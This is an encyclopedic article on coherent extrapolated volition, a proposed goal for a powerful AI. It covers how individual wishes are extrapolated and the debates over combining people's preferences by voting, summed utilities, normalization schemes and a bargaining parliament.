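# Coherent extrapolated volition and the proposals to exclude preferences for harming particular people

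## What coherent extrapolated volition proposes

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it in 2004. Under CEV, the AI would do what humanity would want it to do if people knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. In a later version, a delegate for each person bargains in a parliament. Thomas Cederborg pointed out in 2023 that the bargaining rule gives outsized power to anyone who wants others to suffer. Martin Randall and others have since suggested ways to exclude such wishes. Most of this debate is in posts and comment threads on LessWrong, an online forum, and some of its claims rest on a single exchange between two people.

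### The problem of choosing a goal

A sovereign AI pursues an open-ended goal without waiting for instructions, so somebody has to choose the goal beforehand. Even if the AI pursues exactly what its makers specify, they may be wrong about what is good, and billions of other people disagree with them and with each other.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) thought the common suggestion of giving an AI a few sound moral principles would go badly even if the AI followed them as intended. He pictured human motivation as a sum of components, U1(x), U2(x) and so on up to perhaps U245(x), where x is an outcome. Programmers who wrote ten principles would capture at most ten components, and those imperfectly. A powerful AI would then sacrifice the other 235 wherever that served the ten, for instance by taking away everyone's liberty to keep them safe.

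Telling the AI to do whatever is right does not help either. Yudkowsky objects in a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, that a programmer has to supply a question a machine can compute, and "right" does not yet specify one. CEV is his attempt to supply such a question.

### The formula of 2004

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky would say his volition is for box B. Someone who knows the facts and gives him box A has not helped him. Extrapolation means working out a person's volition from the person as he is.

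The formula, which Yudkowsky calls poetic, applies this to humankind. It describes what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and continues for five more clauses. Knowing more covers cases like Fred's. Thinking faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better, covers a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks but would see and prefer a simpler way after another week's thought. Being more the people we wished we were covers the traits a person would remove from himself if he could. A desire that someone disowns on reflection may therefore not be part of his volition, although whether this always excludes malice is a separate and disputed question.

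In the next clause, people grow up further together. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell, partly because he thought that social life makes people kinder. The proposal also restricts when the AI acts. The AI should leave the options open where humanity's future course depends on decisions that people have not yet made, and it should act only where people's wishes reinforce each other. The second restriction requires some rule for combining wishes.

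The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself. A person's volition should contain only the desires he would want it to contain, and the AI determines which those are before it works out what he wants done. The procedure may also rewrite or replace itself if people would want that. Yudkowsky therefore called CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out which arrangement humanity would choose. Humanity might choose a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all.

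### Extrapolating one person

On Arbital, Yudkowsky explains the method with the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice. You open the refrigerator and find only lemonade. In your rough model of your friend's mind, you change only the belief about what the refrigerator holds, keeping your friend's tastes fixed, and ask what the altered friend would request. The answer is lemonade, so you bring that.

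Yudkowsky extrapolates in three directions, the simplest of which is more knowledge. The second gives the model of a person more time and more arguments. Somebody who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The third is self-understanding, together with some self-control. A campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes because he is bitter towards the people who wear them believes he is acting out of goodness, but he would change his mind if he saw the bitterness in a printout of his emotions. Yudkowsky concedes that this third direction raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

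The lemonade case is easy because the altered friend is almost the same person as the real one. For harder cases, the 2004 paper introduces three rough measures. *Distance* is how far the extrapolated wish is from what the person could accept now. At short distance, he would agree as soon as somebody explained it; at medium distance, he would agree only after long education and argument; at long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as in a man who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. When spread and muddle are too large, a young AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

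Yudkowsky did not expect the AI to simulate individuals perfectly, but he thought estimates could suffice for basic decisions. The AI might, for example, be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of a perfectly extrapolated population would accept some proposition. He also warned people against extrapolating each other's volitions, because humans do it badly and like to interfere in other people's lives for their supposed good. In his view, someone helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to. CEV would have a machine go further, so the case for it depends on the machine being much better at extrapolation than any human.

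The task may not be well defined. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, complained that Yudkowsky ridiculed proposals to read human values from smiling faces, yet assumed a system that could recognise human screams. The complaint is partly justified because the 2004 text leaves out the technical side, but Yudkowsky had a different source of evidence in mind, namely a readout or model of the person's brain state.

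Choosing a method of extrapolation is a harder problem. Thomas Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, observes that people who are not themselves extrapolated must define extrapolation, and that nobody knows much about what kind of mind it would produce. A reader's comment on the Arbital page gives an example from the philosophical literature on ideal advisers, which it credits to Sobel. A perfected version of a person might look back at the original's life, find it hopelessly inferior and recommend death. The commenter suggests giving the idealised self only knowledge and skills that the original could have gained with enough time. That seems sensible, but the designers would have to make this decision in advance too.

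### Utility functions and the comparison of people

Later arguments about CEV mostly represent each person by a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, including gambles, to show how strongly the person prefers it. The person's preferences between gambles determine these numbers. For example, someone might like orange juice best, lemonade second and nothing least, with juice set at 1 and nothing at 0. If she is indifferent between lemonade for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of juice and a 30 per cent chance of nothing, lemonade gets 0.7.

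Real people fit this scheme only roughly. Yudkowsky wrote that human psychology does not run on utility functions and that the formalism is somewhat mismatched to it. On Arbital he describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function can represent her preferences, because the number for onions would have to be larger than itself. He argues that one could still help her by offering all three toppings at once and seeing which she takes, finding out which she enjoys most, or working out what she would ask for if she learned that her preferences were circular. These methods can give different answers, so building an extrapolation procedure that outputs a utility function involves making some choices on her behalf.

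Comparing two people's utilities requires a further assumption. The 0 and the 1 in the juice example were arbitrary. If u(x) represents a person's preferences, then so does a·u(x) + b for any positive a and any b, because the new numbers rank every outcome and every gamble the same way. The choice of scale makes no difference for one person, but it can change the result when utilities are added across people. Suppose Ann's function gives a new park 10 and a new library 0, and Ben's gives the park 0 and the library 6. The sum favours the park by 10 to 6. Doubling Ben's numbers represents the same preferences, but the library then wins by 12 to 10. Ann's and Ben's preferences don't determine which scale is correct, so any rule that adds utilities across people needs a common scale from another source.

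Cederborg shows how much the result can depend on that scale. One reasonable-sounding rule stretches or shrinks each person's utility function until all have the same variance across the available options, then picks the option with the highest sum. He imagines a man called Bob who gives maximum utility to one option and minimum utility to all the rest. Ordinary people instead give many options close to their maximum utility and many others close to their minimum.

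As a rough calculation, suppose an ordinary person puts half of N options at 0 and half at 1. The standard deviation is then 1/2, and rescaling it to 1 leaves a gap of 2 between best and worst. Bob's standard deviation is about 1/√N, so after rescaling, his one good option stands about √N above the others. Even if eight billion ordinary people all place Bob's option at the bottom and agree on a rival at the top, Bob wins once √N exceeds 16 billion, which happens when there are more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. Cederborg's options are designs for a successor AI, including designs that give each person's representative anything from 0 to 10²⁰ votes. The vote totals for just two people can combine in about 10⁴⁰ ways, which is already far more options than Bob needs to win.

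Bob is an extreme, invented case. Cederborg claims the result for variance and two related rules, and the example does not prove that every common scale fails. But it shows that a scale that applies the same formula to everyone can let one person with an unusual mind determine the whole decision. This is a reason to be interested in procedures where delegates bargain and each consults only its own person's numbers.

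### Whose wishes count

CEV would extrapolate from the volitions of all humans alive when the AI starts. This includes people with no power to object, such as very young children and tribes who have never heard of AI. The Arbital version also includes cryonics patients, if they can be retrieved. Yudkowsky's reasons for including all these people are that they will live in the resulting future, that ignoring them seems worse than ignoring the dead, that their relatives might be offended if they were left out, and that a simple boundary is easier to agree on.

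He gives three reasons for leaving animals out. First, if people would conclude on reflection that animals matter, their extrapolated wishes will include that concern, whereas including animals from the start locks in an answer that might be wrong. Second, extrapolated animals might have very strange preferences. He imagines them outvoting humanity and choosing a world where uplifted animals rule over other, suffering animals. Third, humans disagree about animals, so he thinks it is fair that those who care about them should spend some of their own influence on protecting them.

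Yudkowsky sees that the AI's builders could also use the first two reasons to exclude the rest of humanity. They could say that they might be wrong to include everyone, and that they could care about others without giving them a vote. The argument must therefore rest mainly on the third reason, along with the political fact that animals do not fund the project, decide whether to permit it, or get angry at people who try to take over the world.

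The dead are harder to exclude than animals, since their wishes would be far less alien and some of them contributed to the project's ideas. Yudkowsky still leaves them out for simplicity. "Everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiation because it stands out. If the living would want to include the physicist Leo Szilard, they can do so afterwards. The 2004 paper likewise leaves the admission of chimpanzees to a later round.

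This defence draws the boundary mainly by who can object and what is easy to agree on, and less by whose interests matter. Anyone who thinks that animals have claims of their own will find that unsatisfying, because animals' protection then depends on how many humans care about them and how much. In 2023, Adrià Moret proposed a "sentientist" version that takes sentient non-humans into account. LessWrong's index page on the subject, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, lists it among many variants. A commenter on the Arbital page also disputes that equal weight for all living people stands out from the alternatives. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, an old-fashioned person might want to include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many might speak for future generations. The commenter thinks that none of these options is so obvious that people who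 prefer another could not argue against it.

### What the design is for

One purpose of CEV is to avoid making its makers' errors permanent. On Arbital, Yudkowsky asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had built a superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle. Letting those values drift would not have solved the problem, because not every change is an improvement. They needed a general description of valid changes, such as changes of mind that come from learning facts or hearing more arguments. The 2004 paper makes the same point with racial segregation on buses, which was within living memory, and adds that some present practice may look as bad to our descendants.

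This purpose is hard to reconcile with the need to check the machine. If the Greeks had looked at the output of their own CEV, they would have seen a future without glorious deaths and might have overruled it, but if they had refused to look, they might have missed a fault in the program and perished. Yudkowsky's compromise is to let a single judge see the result and either approve or stop it, but not edit it. In 2004 he wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He admits that the judge's task would still be hard, because even a good future would contain something to horrify people today, much as the year 2000 would have horrified most people in 1800.

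CEV also aims to give nobody a motive to fight over the AI's goal. Yudkowsky asks what careful programmers from al-Qaeda would advise an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. He could accept only advice that they would also accept from him, and Yudkowsky thinks this leads both sides to recommend extrapolating volition and including everybody. He does not claim to have proved this, and he writes that he does not know whether cautious projects would still find something to fight over.

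Two replies suggest that they would. Hibbard argued that a theory whose followers are meant to stay out of politics does nothing about rival developers, and that a government would take over a small group that came close to success. The commenter who questioned equal weights added that such weights would greatly reduce the influence of some people, including almost every researcher, investor and regulator. Removing reasons for conflict would presumably mean giving each party enough to make defection pointless, which may look more like the present distribution of power than like equal shares. A vastly richer future would make this less of a problem for people who want pleasant lives, but it would help less with people who have strong views about how the whole world should go, because their wishes compete for the same resources however many there are.

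The third purpose is to offer a procedure that people can accept while they disagree about results. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives the analogy of two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. One puts it at 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other at 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Each would object to an AI with the other's number built in, and both would reject a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams. But they can agree to build an AI that weighs evidence properly and let it find the answer.

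The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the electron has one mass, while Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that all humans are asking the same moral question deep down. Alice may expect her extrapolated wishes to differ permanently from Bob's. The remaining argument is about persuasion. Alice can't give Carol, Dennis and Evelyn a reason to prefer her volition to Bob's unless hers is closer to theirs, and at that point they may as well extrapolate everyone. This argument works best before anyone knows the outcome, because somebody who already expects to lose by the procedure, or to suffer from it, has an obvious reason to refuse.

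### Whether anyone will use it

In 2004 Yudkowsky added a remark that his essay was "already obsolete" two days after he wrote it. He was correcting his confusion of CEV as a starting procedure with CEV as a permanent arrangement to live under, not withdrawing the idea. He now wanted the starting procedure without the permanent arrangement's built-in rules. He also said that he might scrap the whole thing in 2005, but his Arbital account, written years later, defends it.

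Yudkowsky does not recommend CEV as the first goal to try. On Arbital he proposes to begin with a "Task AGI", a general AI that carries out limited tasks, and to use it to remove the immediate danger from other AI projects. CEV is his proposal for what everyone could agree in advance to do next. He would delay it because an autonomous, open-ended mission is harder to make safe than a limited one, because the goal refers back to itself, and because terms such as "know more" already carry value judgements. A machine might have to learn what people mean by their instructions before anyone could instruct it to carry out CEV. In a 2023 note that accepts Cederborg's criticism of the parliament, he went further and wrote that CEV was probably not a good thing for unenhanced humans to attempt even after long deliberation.

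Seth Herd, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, doubts that such goals will matter for the first powerful systems. In a comment on Cederborg's January 2025 post, he argued that an AI that follows instructions is easier to build and more likely to appear than one that holds humanity's values, and that developers would rather align an AI with their own goals than with everyone's. Cederborg replied that building an instruction-following AI does not rule out a sovereign one later. Yudkowsky's own plan is to build a limited AI first and implement CEV second, and a coalition of governments strong enough to enforce a pause in AI development might also be strong enough to decide what comes after it. Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, held that nobody should ever create a sovereign AI, and Cederborg had similarly answered that what matters is whether somebody might create one.

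Herd agreed with nearly all of this, except the pause, which he thought too unlikely to deserve attention. Cederborg added that the choice of goal cannot be left to an obedient AI, however clever, because people disagree about which goal to choose and about how to settle such disagreements. Somebody has to pick a rule before the AI has anything definite to work out. The dispute is a short exchange in a comment thread, and neither man offers evidence about what developers or governments will do. But Cederborg can assume less and still reach his conclusion. Even if Herd is right about the first systems, studying CEV can still be worthwhile, provided there is a fair chance that someone later builds a sovereign AI in a hurry.

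Writers continued to refer to CEV in 2025 and 2026, often to depart from it. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, a January 2025 essay on founding documents for a superintelligence, counts it among earlier attempts with limitations. In December 2025 Roger Dearnaley published an alternative that starts from evolutionary psychology. The meaning of the term has also loosened. According to the April 2026 version of LessWrong's index page, people often use "CEV" for what an idealised version of one person would want, apart from any plan to build an AI for humanity.

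The LessWrong author habryka (2026) used that narrower sense in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, which defends the extrapolated wishes of a ruler he considers a pretty bad man. A counter-post, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, argues the opposite, and a comment there connects the dispute with Herd's forecast. If developers solve alignment, the commenter expects the AI to follow instructions, and expects human rivalry to leave someone fairly power-hungry in charge of it. The future would then depend on what that one person would want after reflection, with no parliament to restrain him.

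## How the wishes of many people become one decision

The 2004 version of CEV does not include a parliament. Bargaining was proposed later, as one of several ways to reach a decision when people still disagree after extrapolation. The main alternatives are voting and adding up utilities.

### Coherence in the 2004 paper

Coherence is Yudkowsky's word for strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with no strong disagreement to counter it. It rises as more people actively agree and falls as more people actively disagree. It also rises when people hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy, so a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent.

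A person's wish counts for less if it is unpredictable (spread), self-contradictory (muddle) or far from anything she could accept now (distance). Yudkowsky gives no formula for this weighting. He calls the three quantities ad hoc and expects to replace them with something more elegant.

Yudkowsky asks for less agreement among people when the AI would rule out one future than when it would steer everyone into one. If a thousand futures were open, for example, ruling out one would leave people 999 to choose from, while steering everyone into one would take away the other 999. He wants the starting procedure to be cautious about approving actions and to check carefully for objections.

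Distance and spread should also weaken a command more than they weaken a warning. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that people's remote future selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. On that evidence, he would let the AI stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, but not fill their lives with cheesecake.

Requiring more agreement for an AI to act than to refrain makes sense if a mistaken prohibition usually does less harm than a mistaken command. It is less obviously right where present conditions are bad. Yudkowsky, for example, would like to change the rule that people age, weaken and die. An AI with this requirement would leave that rule in place for longer, and people would die in the meantime.

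On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives an example of what the AI should do when people's wishes conflict. If the procedure finds that people agree in not wanting to be eaten by a paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, but want different pizza toppings, the AI should protect them from the maximiser and leave the toppings alone. If the procedure found no agreement even about the maximiser, Yudkowsky would suspect that somebody had chosen a silly definition of a person's volition. He also warns against trying a dozen definitions until one gives acceptable answers, because the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

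### Disagreement about how to settle disagreement

Pizza is an easy case because everyone can eat a different one. But people can't all get their way about whether anyone may farm animals, or about what to do with a distant galaxy. If the AI doesn't decide such a matter, whoever acts first will decide it.

Yudkowsky compares a shared decision to bringing juice to two people when you can bring only one kind. He says you should bring a kind that both like. If there is none, you should find one that one person likes and the other is lukewarm about, and "flip a coin or something" to decide who wins. But the two might not agree to a coin flip. The thirstier one might want you to consider who needs the juice more, and someone with many friends in the room might want a vote.

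The AI could ask people, after extrapolation, which rule they would choose. Yudkowsky intends something like this, since CEV is a starting procedure that may replace itself. But the AI would still need a rule for combining their answers. Yudkowsky ran into this difficulty while writing the 2004 paper. He had made the AI's influence depend on the balance of agreement, which tends to produce compromises. He then saw that people would also have to compromise on whether to keep that rule, so they would hardly ever abolish it.

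Yudkowsky came to treat his rules about coherence and influence only as possible features of a pleasant permanent arrangement. He would allow them in the starting procedure only if they did not obstruct its replacement by something better. A sufficiently strong win might then justify rewriting the procedure entirely. This makes change easier, but the programmers still have to decide what counts as a win and how strong it must be.

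Cederborg generalises the difficulty in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. If someone sets out to extrapolate one person and changes nothing, the result is the person herself, who can object to a bad extrapolation. Doing the same with billions of people leaves billions of people who want different things. They have a common will only after somebody chooses a rule for combining them, and different reasonable rules produce groups that want completely different things. Cederborg therefore denies that an AI could find the right rule by being clever, and his argument seems sound as far as a neutral solution goes. People can still compare the rules by what each would do to them, as Cederborg himself does.

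### Majority rule

Many methods of voting among more than two options meet the Condorcet criterion, which means that if one option would beat every other in a one-on-one vote, the method chooses it.

Cederborg imagines a majority of 51 per cent who agree about everything and think it would be sort of nice, other things being equal, if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Their favourite outcome beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so every method that meets the Condorcet criterion selects it. The majority barely cares, while the minority would give up almost anything to prevent it, but one-on-one votes don't take strength of feeling into account. Scott Garrabrant has proposed a version of the criterion in which people vote on lotteries over outcomes. This doesn't change the result, because a lottery certain to produce the majority's favourite outcome beats every other lottery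 by 51 to 49.

A bloc of four billion people who agree about everything is hard to imagine. Cederborg replies that extrapolation and clever AIs would make such blocs more important to consider than they are in ordinary politics, especially if many people value sharing the majority's values for its own sake. The argument also works with a weaker assumption. Suppose the 51 per cent disagree about everything else, but each of them prefers any given future with the harm added to the same future without it. Then every harmless future loses a one-on-one vote to its harmful version, so none can be a Condorcet winner.

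In majority votes between pairs of options, there may be no option that beats all the others. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the standard example of three equal groups. From best to worst, one group ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Condorcet criterion therefore selects no option, and an AI that took these votes one at a time could keep switching between the three without settling on one.

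Majority rule works tolerably in democracies because persecuting a minority is difficult and risky. Voters elect people to offices with limited powers, and a narrow majority with only a weak wish to hurt the minority won't vote for a policy that leads to civil war. A sufficiently powerful AI could carry out the same policy without harm or risk to the majority. Its designers could forbid certain outcomes in advance, as a constitution does, but they would then be choosing the protections themselves and could not justify them by the vote.

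### Adding up utilities

Adding up people's utilities takes into account how strongly they feel. If 49 per cent of people would lose nearly everything and 51 per cent would gain very little, the harmful option would be rejected, provided that everyone's utilities are measured on a common scale that reflects the size of those losses and gains.

The best-known argument for sums is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Let u₁ to uₙ be the utility functions of n people, and suppose that the AI's preferences between gambles also fit a utility function, W. Suppose further that whenever every person is indifferent between two gambles, the AI is indifferent too. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem states that W must then be a weighted sum of the people's utilities, plus a constant:

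W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

If the AI must also prefer a gamble whenever somebody prefers it and nobody objects, the weights can all be positive.

The proof begins by noting that if two gambles give every person the same utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so W must be the same for both. W therefore depends only on the list of people's utilities. A gamble with equal chances of x and y gives each person the average of her utilities for x and y, and the gamble's W must be the average of W(x) and W(y). The same holds for unequal chances, with both averages weighted by those chances. A function of the list that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum of the utilities plus a constant.

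The theorem does not determine the weights. Doubling Ben's utilities and halving his weight leaves W the same, so a weight has no meaning until the scale of the utility function it multiplies is fixed. Even with the scales fixed, any positive weights satisfy the conditions, including weights that make Ann's preferences count a million times as much as Ben's. Harsanyi, who also wanted to leave malicious preferences out of the sum, needed further assumptions to compare one person with another.

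The anonymous LessWrong post *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) argued that CEV runs into Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings can satisfy four modest fairness conditions and always produce a consistent ranking. The post added that knowing how strongly people prefer things does not avoid the problem, because Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler had extended the theorem to utilities in 1977. A commenter, Qiaochu_Yuan, answered that Harsanyi's theorem was more relevant. Kalai and Schmeidler treat a utility function and all its rescaled versions as the same, so anyone adding two people's functions must first put them on a standard scale, which can change when an option is added or removed.

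Suppose Ann prefers a park to a library, while Ben and Cara prefer the library. If each person gives their best option 1 and their worst 0, and the scores are added, the library wins by 2 to 1. If the list also includes a rubbish tip, Ben and Cara, who detest the tip, give the library 1, the park 0.9 and the tip 0. Ann dislikes the tip as much as the library, so she gives the park 1 and the other two 0. The park now wins by 2.8 to 2, although nobody wanted the tip and nobody's preference between the park and the library has changed.

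Using actual utilities on a fixed common scale would avoid this. But Qiaochu_Yuan pointed out that it would bring back the problem of utility monsters, people whose preferences are so strong that they outweigh everyone else's. Another commenter, gwern, added that people would have a large incentive to become one.

In the comment thread, Yudkowsky asked what was supposed to go wrong if one simply added the utility functions, and identified the scaling factor as the big issue. He doubted that equal gains in utility make a fair trade. He would rather reject a deal than give a paperclip maximiser a star's worth of paperclips for each small happy being he gained, even if the deal left him better off. He suggested that the scale should perhaps depend on how much matter a trade affects. He also imagined an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money, so that strong feelings would affect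 what people buy but not how much they can spend. He did not develop these ideas into a rule in the thread.

### Why equal variance does not give equal influence

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, try to put utility functions on a common scale by using their statistical properties. They mainly discuss one person who is unsure which of several moral theories is right, but they think their arguments are also relevant to comparisons between people. They judge methods by a principle of "equal say", under which equally credible theories should have equal influence on the decision.

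They reject the scale that sets everyone's best option at 1 and worst at 0. Their example is Sophie, who puts 99 per cent of her confidence in a form of utilitarianism and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying. She could save her family by lying to a murderer at her door. Her utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, so the fate of one family is a tiny fraction of it. On the absolutist scale, the lie is at the very bottom. After rescaling, the lie counts as badly for the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony count for the utilitarian one, so the absolutist theory determines her choice despite having only 1 per cent of her confidence. Among people, this scale would favour those who see most options as either best or worst over those who can imagine remote extremes.

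Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer to give every function the same variance. Variance is the average squared distance of a function's values from their mean. They derive this rule from two formal versions of equal say. It treats Sophie's two theories more evenly, but it fails against Bob, the man in Cederborg's thought experiment who wants exactly one option and doesn't care about the others.

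With N equally weighted options, Bob's favourite scores about √N above the rest, while someone who likes half the options scores those only 2 above the others. If N exceeds 4M², Bob therefore outvotes M such people, even if they all rank his option at the bottom and the same rival at the top.

The two related scales under which Bob also wins equalise the average distance from the median option and the average difference between two options drawn at random. The same assumptions give these results:

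| What the scale makes equal | Bob's lead for his option | Each opponent's lead for the rival | Options Bob needs against 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | about √N | 2 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Average distance from the median | N | 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Average difference between two options | about N/2 | 2 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Best and worst option | 1 | 1 | no number is enough |

This arithmetic is only an illustration, but the result does not depend on ordinary people dividing the options in half. If their utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each person has a range of about 3.5 after rescaling to equal variance, and Bob needs about 7.7 × 10²⁰ options. Cederborg thinks ordinary people never become as extreme as Bob because they tolerate small changes. Someone whose ideal world contains many people leading pleasant lives would be almost as happy with a world where those people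 and their circumstances are slightly different. He therefore has a great many near-best options and, for similar reasons, a great many near-worst ones.

The calculation also assumes, less plausibly, that all options have equal weight. Every scale of this kind needs some weighting of the options, except the one based on the best and worst options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose weighting the options by the probabilities that the decision-maker assigns them before learning anything about the world. If Bob's option has a share p of the total weight, his lead is about 1/√p. The designers could therefore limit his power by grouping similar options and giving each group a substantial share. But Bob does not regard those options as similar, and other people would also disagree about the groups. If the prior probability were spread over every possible successor AI, his favourite would have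 a tiny share and his lead would remain enormous.

This matters little in the main use of equal variance, where one person weighs different theories. If she is choosing among a hundred actions, a theory like Bob's gets a lead of about 10, and she presumably has very little confidence in it. Cederborg accepts that the problem does not arise there, but it does arise when designers apply the rule to billions of people and an astronomical number of possible AIs.

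### From moral theories to a parliament of people

The parliament also began as a tool for one person who is unsure about ethics. In *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggests that she imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the probability she gives it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. If she gives 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism (the view that we should bring about the greatest total happiness), she might donate part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly, because the utilitarian delegates give up their influence on most matters to get their way on the one they consider most important.

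In what Bostrom calls an extra trick, the delegates act as if each action's chance of being chosen were proportional to its share of the votes, but the action with the most votes always wins. If they knew the real rule, a bloc with 51 per cent would have no reason to bargain with anyone. If the parliament really drew lots, the person it decides for would sometimes have to do something that almost every delegate opposed. Bostrom, who was developing the idea with Toby Ord, presented the parliament as a metaphor that left many details open.

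Newberry and Ord supplied some of those details twelve years later. In their version, every delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates may trade votes across motions, propose new options and agree to support a compromise. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 per cent of her credence to a theory that counts only human welfare, which favours the pie. She gives 30 per cent to one that counts vertebrates but not clams, which favours the linguine, 10 per cent to one that counts all animals, which favours the curry, and 20 per cent to a simple prohibition on pork.

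Kira would eat the pie if she followed her most probable theory, or the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, since it has a 50 per cent chance of being so. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it and many have strong reasons to keep the other dishes out of the lottery. Their judgement about the bargaining is plausible, but they say the example lacks the detail needed for a formal verdict.

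An advantage of the parliament is that a theory can't gain delegates by rating everything as enormously important. Its probability fixes its number of votes, and its delegates can only choose where to use them. The main theoretical weakness is the circle of A, B and C. If the parliament decides small matters separately, it can produce a series of decisions that every delegate thinks worse than some other series. Deciding everything in one vote avoids this, but Kira could never work out the result. Newberry and Ord also suspect that fully describing the ideal parliament may be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government.

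Yudkowsky applied the parliament to CEV on Arbital to explain how a few people with a strong preference could outweigh many with a weak one. He wrote that a vegan should not need to seize control of the procedure to protect animals. Most people in a very rich future would not gain a huge amount from hurting animals, so even a small group that strongly objects should be able to stop it.

The Arbital page gives very little detail on how such a parliament would work. The detailed version that people now discuss comes largely from Cederborg (2023), *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, who assembled it from the Arbital page, Bostrom's post and the paper by Newberry and Ord. In this parliamentary version (PCEV), delegates represent billions of people instead of one person's moral theories. Cederborg uses a single vote on which successor AI to build, to keep the parliament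 from cycling among options. An AI powerful enough to carry out CEV might be able to handle a decision of that size.

Deceiving the delegates about the voting rule is harder to justify when they represent people rather than theories. Kira's delegates are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord can stipulate that the delegates don't know the real rule. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would see through the deception over time. In CEV the delegates speak for people who, by definition, know what the AI knows, presumably including how it counts votes. The designers would have to make the delegates bargain as if votes were settled by lot, whether or not the delegates believed it.

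### The random-dictator baseline

Delegates decide whether to accept a deal by comparing it with what they would expect without one. Without a deal, each delegate votes for her own person's favourite outcome, and every vote is assumed to have the same chance of deciding the result. This is equivalent to drawing one delegate at random and letting her decide everything, so people call it the random-dictator baseline. Newberry and Ord avoid the term "random dictator" for their voting method because delegates bargain first and the vote drawn may be for a compromise, but the term does describe what delegates expect if bargaining fails.

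Suppose there are n people, and let xⱼ be person j's favourite outcome. Without a deal, person i can expect a utility of

dᵢ = (1/n)[uᵢ(x₁) + uᵢ(x₂) + … + uᵢ(xₙ)]

Person i's delegate accepts a proposal y only if uᵢ(y) is at least dᵢ. Both numbers come from her own utility function. Multiplying all her utilities by ten would multiply both numbers by ten and leave the answer unchanged, so the test does not require a common scale for comparing different people's utilities.

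This baseline changes the outcome for the 49 per cent whom a slim majority would like to hurt. Suppose the majority values the harmful outcome at 1, a peaceful compromise at 0.99 and the minority's favourite outcome at 0.5. Without a deal, the majority expects 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.5, or about 0.76. If the minority values the same three outcomes at 0, 0.9 and 1, it expects 0.49 without a deal. Both sides do better by voting for the compromise. Cederborg agrees that a majority that barely cares about doing harm would back down at once, but he points out that if delegates knew the largest bloc always wins, a united majority could again do whatever it liked.

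A much smaller group can also protect what matters most to it. Suppose 5 per cent of people care above all about ending animal farming. The other 95 per cent agree on a favourite world that includes animal farming and value it at 1. They value the same world without animal farming at 0.99 and the activists' ideal world at 0.5. Without a deal, they expect 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, so they will give up animal farming in return for the activists' votes on everything else. If the activists are only 1 per cent, the majority expects 0.995 and refuses. The activists might win a smaller concession, such as a ban on the worst farms, if it lowers the value of the outcome for the majority by no more than 0.005.

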